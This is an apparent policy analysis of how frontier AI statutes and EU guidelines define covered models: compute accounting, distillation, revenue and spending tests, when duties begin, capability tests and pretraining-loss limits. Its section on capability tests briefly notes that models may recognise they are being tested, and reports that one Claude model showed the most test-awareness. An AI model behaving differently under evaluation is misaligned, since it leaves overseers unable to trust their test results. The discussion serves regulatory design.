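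The definition of a derivative was flawed because it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. At Foley & Lardner's 2024 price of about $1 for 10^18 operations, $10 million bought about 10^25 operations. Read literally, the bill left out copies fine-tuned with less than that, which is the usual case. The drafters had apparently copied the cost condition from the definition of a new covered model into a definition that was supposed to cover everything smaller.

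Under the European Commission's relative test, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's obligations if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third. A company whose modification does only has to document its own changes and the data it used. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company takes on the heavier obligations.

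If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3×10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3×10^22 for other general-purpose models, since the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23. If the original was trained with 6×10^25 operations, a modifier that knows this can use up to 2×10^25, six times as much as one that has to use the substitute, so modifiers have good reason to ask for the figure.

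The fixed and relative tests can give different results for the same work. If a company uses 4×10^25 operations and $40 million to fine-tune a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, SB 1047 would have made it a developer. Under the EU guidelines it would have no new obligations, because it used 13% of the original compute. As models grow, the fixed test covers modifications that are a smaller share of the original compute, while the relative test exempts larger modifications.

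The one-third rule also has a gap like California's. A model trained with 8×10^24 operations is below the EU's threshold. If another company adds 2.5×10^24, the total of 1.05×10^25 is above the threshold, but the addition is only 31% of the original, so neither company would normally have to notify the Commission. Successive modifications by different companies could take the total much higher in the same way.

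A legislature can close both gaps with a two-part test. A developer would be responsible for a modified model if the total compute, including everyone's earlier work, exceeds the threshold and the developer's own contribution exceeds a minimum. With a minimum of 10^25 operations, company B would be responsible for its model and the student would not. The law should add up the compute a developer uses for successive changes to the same model, so that developers can't stay below the minimum by dividing the work into stages.

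### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Counting the teacher's training would be too broad, because a student that cost a few hundred dollars to train would then exceed the threshold whenever its teacher did. The European Commission therefore excludes the teacher's training. Under its rule on synthetic data, however, the developer must count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs unless those outputs are publicly accessible.

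Counting the operations used to generate a teacher model's outputs would not bring most student models over a 10^26 threshold. If training the student takes 10^25 operations and generating the teacher's outputs takes 5×10^24, the total is 1.5×10^25. SB 53 would not cover this student even if it were nearly as capable as a teacher trained with 3×10^26 operations.

New York's original RAISE Act dealt with this case through a distillation clause with a $5 million minimum, but the 2026 amendments deleted the clause. A legislature that wants to restore it should express the minimum in operations, because a fixed dollar amount buys more operations as computing gets cheaper. At 2024 prices, $5 million bought about 5×10^24 operations.

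The clause should also apply only to training on outputs that the developer deliberately obtained from a particular model. Otherwise it could cover any model trained on web pages, many of which now contain text written by AI.

A developer that distils a competitor's model may not know whether that model is above the threshold. California requires a public report on each new frontier model, but the report does not have to state the model's training compute, or even that it is above 10^26 operations. If it did, the developer could check the report.

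### Estimation error

Even with a complete list of what counts, the total is an estimate. Utilisation is the most uncertain part of the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, which would put the example's main run between 3.1×10^25 and 9.3×10^25 operations. The developer can measure utilisation during the run but has to predict it beforehand. If it expects 40% and achieves slightly more than 45%, the main run and reinforcement learning together exceed 10^26.

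Developers also have to be clear about what their utilisation figure includes. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The Commission does not count these repeated operations because they add nothing to the model's capabilities. Two of the six operations in the 6ND formula are for the model's prediction, so repeating that whole step would raise the number to eight. If the 40% utilisation in the example included this repetition, the true count for the main run would be about 4.7×10^25 instead of 6.2×10^25.

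Estimates based on the model's design avoid this problem but have others. Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters might use 100 billion at a time. With 20 trillion tokens of training data, the 6ND formula correctly gives 1.2×10^25 operations if it counts only the active parameters, but 1.2×10^26 if it counts all of them. The European Commission defines the parameter term in the formula as the total number of parameters, but limits the formula to dense models, in which every parameter is always active. A statute that copied the Commission's formula without that limit would overstate the compute of this mixture-of-experts model tenfold.

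For 23 models with enough public information to use both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use their average, but they call this the geometric mean in one place and the harmonic mean in another. A law that calls for an average has to specify which one, because the choice can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. With estimates of 8.5×10^25 and 1.19×10^26, the geometric mean is 1.01×10^26, which is above California's threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9×10^25, which is below it.

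They also suggest that developers need not track minor items in detail if these make up less than 20% of the total. In the example, synthetic data accounts for 18% of the 1.12×10^26 operations. A legislature that adopted this exemption in a law that counts synthetic data would have to specify that developers may estimate minor items roughly but not omit them. Otherwise, the model in the example would fall below the threshold again.

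The European Commission's guidelines let developers choose how they estimate compute, provided that they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, and developers report it to two significant figures. The guidelines do not cover cases where this margin of error extends across the threshold. SB 53 has no rule on estimation. A developer whose best estimate is 9.2×10^25 operations, below the law's threshold of 10^26, might have used 1.2×10^26.

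One solution is to apply the main duties only when the developer's best documented estimate reaches the threshold, and to require a short notice from any developer whose margin of error reaches it. With a 30% margin, developers would send this notice for estimates above about 7.7×10^25. The regulator could then review the calculation, and a developer that made an honest error near the threshold would not have broken the law.

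### Number formats

Computers can store numbers at different levels of precision, using more or fewer bits. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer using 8-bit numbers can finish the same training in roughly half the time. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. This rule is simple, and it fits evidence from Erben and colleagues that halving the precision from 32 to 16 bits makes little difference to a model's capabilities if the number of operations stays the same.

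The number format does affect the hardware estimate, because the estimate has to use the hardware's peak speed for that format. If the developer in the example had trained with 8-bit numbers and reached 40% of the higher peak, the main run would have taken 1.24×10^26 operations. Using the 16-bit speed by mistake would halve that figure and put the model below the threshold.

SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. California's wording is better, because a developer could argue that training with integers does not count under the EU's. The phrase "in any number format" would also cover future variations.

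The rule should simply count the operations actually performed, as Erben and colleagues recommend, even for experimental models that store parameters in about one bit. They calculate that the usual six operations per parameter and token might fall to 0.16 for such models, but they get this number by comparing how much energy the two kinds of arithmetic use. Regulators who accepted it would be measuring energy for some models and operations for others.

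### Records that an outsider could check

SB 53 does not require developers to publish their training compute, report it to the state or keep records of it. A developer that concludes its model is below the threshold doesn't have to tell anyone. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources they used and to give the documentation on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. Some open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The Commission also expects developers to record their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

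Erben and colleagues give a fairly short list of the records an outsider would need for each stage of training: the number and type of chips, the duration, the utilisation, the number format, the active parameters and the number of training tokens. Averages for each stage are enough. Erben and colleagues advise against demanding logs for each chip, which would be unmanageable because some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

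The inclusion rules discussed above require two more entries. One is the set of weights from which each stage started, so that an auditor can trace a model back through earlier runs and developers. The other is the amount of synthetic data the developer generated, including what it discarded.

With these records, an auditor can calculate total compute in two ways, from the hardware and from the model's design. Since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, Erben and colleagues would treat only an implausible gap, such as a factor of ten, as evidence of false reporting. The comparison would expose a developer that left out most of its compute but not one that recorded 1.1×10^26 operations as 9×10^25.

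Outside evidence of training compute also has limits. Electricity use gives another estimate. A cloud company's billing records set only an upper limit on the training compute it supplied, because the customer may have used the chips for something else, and they omit any work the developer did through other companies. A model that scores far better on tests than its reported compute would suggest may have been trained with more compute than reported, but better training methods could also explain the scores.

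Someone who has seen the original records is the most likely person to expose a small but decisive misstatement. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers at developers and cloud companies. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), the AI Office has since opened one. The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

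A statute also needs to state how long developers must keep the records. SB 1047 would have required them to keep safety test results while a model was available and for five years afterwards. Developers may need to keep records of training compute for longer, because they can start a new model from old weights at any time, and the new model's total compute then includes the compute used to train the old one.

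## Who is bound, and from when

A compute threshold applies to a model, but frontier AI laws place the duties on the model's developer, because only a person or a company can keep records, publish a report or pay a fine. The developer knows how much compute it used, runs the safety tests and decides whether to release the model.

Under SB 53, anyone who "has trained" a frontier model is a frontier developer, apparently permanently, but most of the duties apply only to that developer's frontier models. A company that trained one model with 3×10^26 operations in 2025 and five better ones with 8×10^25 each in 2026 is still a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on any of the five. Anthropic may be in roughly this position, since most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

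Drafters usually add a test of the developer's size, which they have measured by revenue, research spending or number of users. They do this because writing a safety framework and assessing catastrophic risks takes specialist staff, and cheaper computing lets smaller companies reach any fixed threshold.

### SB 53's revenue line

SB 53 had no size test when it reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025. The committee's amendments added a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue, so as not to overburden smaller start-ups. By September the legislature had raised it to $500 million, one of several changes that the committee's later analysis attributes to opponents' concerns. The bill had also gained a lighter set of duties for developers below the line, so the amendments did not reduce everyone's obligations:

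| Annual revenue of a developer with a model above 10^26 | Early July 2025 | With the $100 million line | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | None | Light duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Light duties |
| $800 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

*SB 53 FAQs*, written when the revenue threshold was $100 million, named OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to meet both the revenue and compute conditions.

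Revenue is easy to check because companies already record it for investors and tax authorities. But SB 53 counts gross revenue from any source, so an oil company that trained one frontier model would be a large frontier developer even if it had never sold an AI product. The Act also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer whose revenue rises from $400 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028.

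The clearest gap in coverage is for well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised $1 billion in 2024 before it had a product. If such a laboratory spent $1.5 billion in a year and trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, it would have only the light duties under SB 53. It wouldn't need a safety framework or have to tell the state about risks from using the model internally. The FRONTIER Act's heavier tiers wouldn't cover it either, because they require revenue as well as spending.

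### Spending and user counts

A spending test would cover this laboratory. Ball's draft statute sets the threshold at $1 billion over 36 months, or about $333 million a year, counting spending on data, staff and contractors but not general overheads.

California's SB 27 combines a spending threshold with a compute threshold. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026 and presented it with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta (White 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain that a "very large frontier developer" is one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

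The spending condition mostly determines who is bound. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, a company that spends $1 billion a year on frontier research can easily afford to cross the compute threshold. A high spending threshold makes sense because SB 27's duties are far heavier than SB 53's. SB 27 would limit the share of its computing power that a developer could use for frontier research, and would make it wait before using a new model to automate that research.

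But Lifland and colleagues point out that the $1 billion includes only research on models above 10^25 operations. A company that spent $900 million on those models and $700 million on smaller ones would fall outside the definition. A company could also move some experiments to smaller models to stay outside it.

Ball's draft bases a different duty on the number of users. If minors might foreseeably use its products, a developer with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year, would have to publish a document describing how its AI should behave. A user count suits a duty that protects chatbot users, but it would be a poor test for catastrophic risk, since the laboratory in the example has no users. Ball's definition also counts only people who log in or connect to the developer's system, so it omits anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

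Four hypothetical developers show how much the choice of test matters:

| Developer | SB 53 | SB 27 | Ball's spending test | Ball's user test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product: 2×10^26 operations, $1.5 billion spent in the past year | Light duties | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Chatbot company: 5×10^25 operations, $800 million revenue, $700 million spent in the past year and $1.2 billion in three, 40 million users | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
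| Industrial company with one internal model: 1.5×10^26 operations, $50 billion revenue, $600 million spent in three years | Full duties | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up that gives its models away: 1.5×10^26 operations, $30 million revenue, $700 million spent in three years | Light duties | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

(The spending figures are for research that counts under each test.)

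A drafter who wants the heavier duties to reach both the laboratory and the industrial company can apply them to any developer that meets either a revenue or a spending threshold, as Anthropic did in its June framework. Adding "or spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development" to SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer would extend those duties to the laboratory without affecting the start-up.

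### Affiliates

A size test needs a rule on related companies, or a large company could avoid the test by putting its AI research into a subsidiary with no revenue. SB 53, in the text AGORA reproduces, counts the developer's revenue together with that of every company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it.

The definition of a frontier developer does not add up the compute of affiliated companies. Two subsidiaries of one parent could therefore stay below the threshold by training a model in turn, as two unrelated companies could, with one using 9×10^25 operations and the other adding 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning. A court might count their compute together anyway, but adding the words "together with its affiliates" to the definition would settle the point.

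SB 53 also doesn't define control. Ball's draft sets it at 25% of the voting interests, among other tests. A percentage test is easier to apply, but it can cover companies that are not really under common management. If a technology company held 30% of a start-up's votes, the technology company's research spending could bring the start-up over the $1 billion threshold.

### Universities and open-weight releases

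SB 53's definitions have no exemption for universities. Few could pay for a run of 10^26 operations today, but one that did might face the full duties, because the Act doesn't distinguish tuition and research grants from sales when counting revenue. Stanford's revenue, for example, is billions of dollars a year. New York's original RAISE Act exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. If one of them transferred full rights in a model to a company, the company took on the developer's duties. The EU AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

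An exemption like New York's is reasonable while a university keeps the model for research. It should end when the university releases the model, because the risk from a public model doesn't depend on who trained it. Joint projects also need a rule, since two universities could each contribute 6×10^25 operations to one model and both escape SB 53's duties.

Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. SB 53 covers them because it defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software". They can't monitor what people do with the copies, but the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so they would not break the law by failing to report misuse they didn't know about. The revenue test favours them, since a company that gives its models away may earn very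 little, but Meta would still be a large developer because of its advertising revenue.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose basing coverage on the developer alone. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The second half would bring in a newly funded laboratory before it had spent the money. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*.)

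One argument is that compute no longer identifies the models that matter. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, whose gains came from reinforcement learning and extra computation while answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, even though its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26. Anthropic's disclosure supports the argument, because a test based on research spending would have covered the company regardless of how much compute its models used.

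Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security. It might run hundreds of small models together, or combine a capable model that knows little about pathogens with a weaker one that knows a lot. They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

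Basing the law on the developer would also make it less important to decide what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer-based law could instead require regular reports on any major new capabilities the developer had found in any of its models.

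Companies might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. This is convincing for companies that spend many times the threshold, but for those near it, disputes about accounting would replace disputes about compute. Their sample clause counts spending on research aimed at abilities comparable to human cognition, so a company whose engineers and chips also support its search engine would have some freedom in deciding what to include.

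A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers that spend much less. Even at 2024 prices, a company with a $500 million research budget could train several models above SB 53's threshold and have no duties under the sample clause. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer for risks behind the frontier, but they argue that the leading firms would need special rules in any case.

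They also suggest a compromise, in which a developer that trains one model above a compute threshold becomes subject to rules on *all* its risky activities. A state that already has SB 53 could adopt this with a fairly small change. The legislature could keep the definition of a frontier developer and extend the safety framework to every general-purpose model the company trains, while letting the company explain why particular models pose no catastrophic risk. The framework would then cover leading models below 10^26 operations if their developer had trained at least one model above that threshold.

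### When the duties begin

A law can attach duties to planning a training run, starting it, passing the threshold or releasing the model. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training began. The texts that took effect differ mainly in what they ask of a developer before it reaches the threshold:

| Text | Earliest moment | Duty at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | The company shows an intent to develop a covered model | Tell the federal government about its plans and security |
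| SB 53 | The developer has started training and intends to pass 10^26 | Report critical safety incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | The developer learns that the model will meet the 10^25 threshold | Notify the Commission within two weeks |

The executive order covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models. This gave the government the earliest warning, but it was unclear whether, for example, a pitch to investors would demonstrate intent. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 was more precise. It would have required quarterly reports from companies that were training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months.

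SB 53 starts later. A company that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model counts as a frontier developer during the run, but it doesn't have to tell the state that the run has begun. Incidents during the run may also go unreported, because no frontier model exists until the run passes 10^26. If someone stole the partly trained model at 6×10^25 and used it to injure people, the developer could argue that the theft wasn't reportable because it didn't involve a frontier model. A drafter can avoid this by defining "frontier model" to include any model in training that the developer intends to take past the threshold.

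The EU's two-week notification period starts when a model meets the threshold or when the developer knows that it will, and the earlier of the two usually decides the deadline. Suppose a developer plans a 60-day run of 2×10^25 operations at a steady speed. The run will pass the 10^25 threshold on day 30, which would allow notification as late as day 44. But the developer knows from its plan that the model will meet the threshold, so the two weeks start once the plan is set, perhaps before training begins. The Act's preamble explains that developers have to allocate computing power in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether their model will meet the threshold.

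### Crossing the threshold unplanned

A developer may plan to stop a training run at 9.5×10^25 operations, find that the model is still improving, and extend the run by a tenth, to 1.045×10^26. Under SB 53, it becomes a frontier developer as soon as it decides to go past 10^26. If its revenue was above $500 million the year before, it needs a published safety framework immediately, because the Act has no grace period for writing one.

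Under Ball's draft, a developer's framework is due 120 days after its audited accounts first show that it has passed the spending threshold. A company that passed the $1 billion threshold in February 2027 might not have audited accounts for that year until March 2028, so its framework would be due in July 2028, about 17 months after it passed the threshold.

It would be better to give each duty its own deadline. A developer can send a short notice within two weeks and report incidents from the first day, but may need three or four months to write a good framework. The law can allow that time as long as the developer finishes the framework before releasing the model.

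The law also has to cover developers that discover late that a model has crossed the threshold, for instance when an audit corrects their estimate. If the deadline ran only from discovery, developers near the threshold would have a reason not to calculate their compute carefully. The EU's two-week deadline avoids this because it also runs from the moment the model meets the threshold, whether or not the developer has noticed. A statute could be more lenient about honest mistakes by running the deadline from when the developer knew or should have known that the model had met the threshold.

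Developers sometimes abandon a training run before it reaches the threshold. SB 53 handles this fairly well, because a company that no longer intends to use that much compute stops being a frontier developer, unless it has trained another frontier model. A law that requires advance notice should let the developer withdraw the notice if it abandons the run.

### Models that stay inside the company

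Developers may use a model in their own research for months before releasing it, or never release it. *SB 53 FAQs* notes that a company can be a large developer under the bill without deploying any model. But a developer must publish a transparency report only when it *deploys* a frontier model, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for purposes other than mainly developing or evaluating it.

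Large frontier developers must cover internal use in their safety frameworks and send the state a summary of any assessment of its risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The July 2025 version would have made them publish these assessments, but the final Act keeps the summaries confidential. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send them. The laboratory with no revenue could therefore use its 2×10^26 model to design the next one without reporting anything to the public or the state, unless a critical safety incident occurred.

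SB 27 would regulate internal use directly by barring a developer from using a model to automate frontier AI research for a set period after last changing its weights. During that period, the developer could still train and test the model, offer it to customers and use it for safety work. The bill does not yet state how long the period would be. It applies only to models above 10^25 operations, and Lifland and colleagues warn that a new model below that threshold may already be better at research than the older, larger models the developer could still use.

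A simpler change for a transparency law like SB 53 would be to make the report due when the developer releases the model or begins to use it extensively in its own work, whichever comes first. SB 53 already requires large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively internally", though a drafter would need to define that phrase. The developer could send the report to the state, which would keep it confidential until the model was released.

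## Whether to add a test of what the model can do

Legislators are worried about models that can help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. Compute, revenue and spending are proxies for that ability. A law can also define the models it covers by the ability itself, instead of compute or alongside it.

The main argument for adding a capability test, in *Legal Considerations*, is that it keeps the definition accurate as training becomes more efficient. SB 1047's abandoned performance test had the same aim. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations strengthens the argument. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

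A capability definition would also treat similar models alike. Maldonado objects that under compute thresholds, two models with identical capabilities may face different rules because one developer distilled its model from a stronger one or relies on long reasoning when the model is used.

### Why capability is hard to write into law

A developer can't test a model until it exists, so a law based on capability alone could regulate release but would be a poor basis for requiring security during training. Testing partly trained versions helps a little, but the model may pass a test a month after failing it.

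Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models, also become less useful for telling leading models apart as scores rise. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A legal threshold of 85% set in 2023 would have singled out GPT-4. By 2025, the same threshold would have covered models well behind the frontier, and no higher threshold on that test could have separated the leading models from the rest.

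Saturated tests are a particular problem for a developer trying to show that its model is not dangerous. As *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out, companies justify releasing models partly by citing upper limits on the risk. A test that the model passes easily can't establish such a limit.

Results also depend on how the tester prompts and equips the model. For each of its benchmarks, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives a low forecast for models with basic prompts and tools and a high forecast for models with optimised ones. If a law covers any model that "can" carry out a cyberattack, two competent testers could therefore reach opposite answers, and a developer that wanted to avoid the duties would have a reason to test badly. A model may add to the error if it recognises that it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that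 Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested among four recent Claude models that Anthropic compared.

Even with perfect tests, a vague standard gives developers poor notice of their duties. Executive Order 14110's broad definition, for example, required "high levels of performance" without specifying how high. *Legal Considerations* warns that an uncertain definition will lead some companies to do more than the law requires out of caution and others to break it by accident. It suggests that specific tests fit better in regulations, which an agency can update, and that general descriptions are more typical of statutes.

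### Compute spent answering queries

A model can become more capable after training if it uses more compute on each question. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries again before it answers. Separate software can also run the model many times in parallel and keep the best answer. These methods don't change the model's parameters, so they don't add to its training compute.

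A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2×10^11 operations per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2×10^14 operations and an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 2×10^16. On many reasoning tests, a hundredfold increase like this raises the score from about 20% to about 80%, although some models stop improving earlier. The model's training compute under SB 53 is the same for both answers.

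*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that changes like this threaten to undermine frontier AI laws and recommends more transparency. Adding query compute to the training total would not help much, because the total would then depend on how much people use the model. Ten billion of the longer answers would take 2×10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold, but producing them would not make the model more capable. A limit on compute per query would be more relevant, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can exceed it.

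A statute can deal with query compute more easily by specifying test conditions. It could require developers to test each model with the most compute per query that they use themselves or offer to any customer, and to test it again before substantially raising that amount. For open-weight models, the statute could base the amount on what a well-funded outsider could afford.

The same clause should cover tools. Sexton (2026) notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that agentic systems such as OpenAI Codex and OpenClaw, which let a model operate a computer, fall outside rules on models. Testing the model with the tools its developer supplies would assess some of the abilities that these systems give it.

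### Forms a capability test can take

The EU AI Act's "high-impact capabilities" are a general standard. When the Commission considers designating a model, it applies the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the types of input and output;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations;
- the model's reach in the EU market;
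- the number of registered end users.

Only the fifth criterion measures capability directly. The Annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so the Commission could designate a small model with excellent test results or a less capable one with very many users. This flexibility is useful to a regulator that decides on individual models. It would work badly in SB 53, because California developers have to classify their own models and would have to guess how a court might weigh the criteria.

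A comparison with a reference model from a specified date is more definite. SB 1047 referred to a hypothetical model from 2024, but a statute could name a real one, such as OpenAI's o3. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic has its own version. In Anthropic's version, o3 scores 149, while Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 score between 169.9 and 179.4. A law covering models at least as capable as o3 would cover all four, whatever their training compute.

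Such a law would have to specify the tests and, if it used an index, the version of that index. The agency would also need continued access to o3 after OpenAI retired it. Epoch AI has described average progress at the frontier as about 0.6 units a year, which is on a different scale from Anthropic's. Like SB 1047's test, the law would cover more models over time.

That growth is easier to defend if the law names specific dangerous capabilities, because a model that helps people make biological weapons is no safer when many other models can do the same. Developers already list such capabilities in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the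 model and some without, and evaluators compare their success rates.

The statute or a regulation would still have to state how large a difference counts. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 10 of another 40 succeed with it, an increase from 10% to 25%. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −1 to +31 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a very large one. The drafter therefore has to decide who has the burden of proof. This developer would have the duties if they apply unless the developer can rule out a serious increase, but not if they apply only when someone proves an increase.

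Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest a way to set the capability threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A regulator would first decide how much additional risk is acceptable, for example how far AI may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. It would then work back to the capability at which risk would exceed that limit. They would let this calculation inform the threshold but not determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

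### Designation by an agency

An agency can also designate models individually, as the European Commission can. Sexton notes that the California and New York laws do not explicitly provide for this. Designation gives a developer clear notice of its status, but the decision may arrive after the model is already in use.

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, define frontier models. CAISI would consult the private sector, base the definition on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. Sexton also favours having the federal government designate frontier models with CAISI's help, because only a federal standard could apply throughout the country.

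CAISI has relevant expertise, and regular updates would address benchmark saturation. But the proposal leaves the drafting problems to CAISI, which would still have to choose tests and specify prompts, tools and query compute. Developers would still not know before training whether a model would qualify. CAISI's closer work with developers is also voluntary, so a company could avoid designation by refusing access. Congress would need to give the agency a right to test models and a deadline for its decisions, and set a compute threshold that applies until the first definition is ready. A developer should also be able to respond to the evidence before the duties begin.

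### The exchange over pretraining loss

In late 2026, two companies published data on perplexity, a measure that comes between compute and capability. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity. The developers would commit not to cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki proposed voluntary limits on training, but a legal definition could also use perplexity.

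Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss. If a model assigns probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i* in a text of *n* tokens, its loss is

L = −(1/*n*) × Σ log pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L, when the logarithm is natural. A model that predicts the text better has a lower value of both. Pachocki's reasons for using loss are that it summarises broad ability in one number, saturates less easily than benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 measured about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, Pachocki places the emergence of transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8.

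Kaplan's reply of 4 December included figures from both companies that show how much loss misses by leaving out reinforcement learning:

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's scale | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
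| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A law that covered OpenAI models with a loss below 0.89 would have included GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are on separate scales. Their capability scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

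In 2026 loss and capability improved together again, so the mismatch may be largest when developers concentrate on post-training. A legislature can't predict when they will next do so. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

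Kaplan also argues that developers could easily manipulate loss. Changing how training ends or using a different training objective would make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every Z in the test text. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to see whether hidden abilities appeared. Even then, auditors might not be able to tell whether an unusual training method was manipulation or ordinary research.

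Kaplan argues that a general capability score is harder to manipulate because the developer has to make its product worse or lie about it. This is a good argument for general indexes, but it doesn't apply to tests for dangerous abilities. Few customers pay for help with pathogens, so a developer loses little by making a model appear weak at it. A statute should therefore require developers to test a version without safeguards and to give outside evaluators enough access to repeat the tests.

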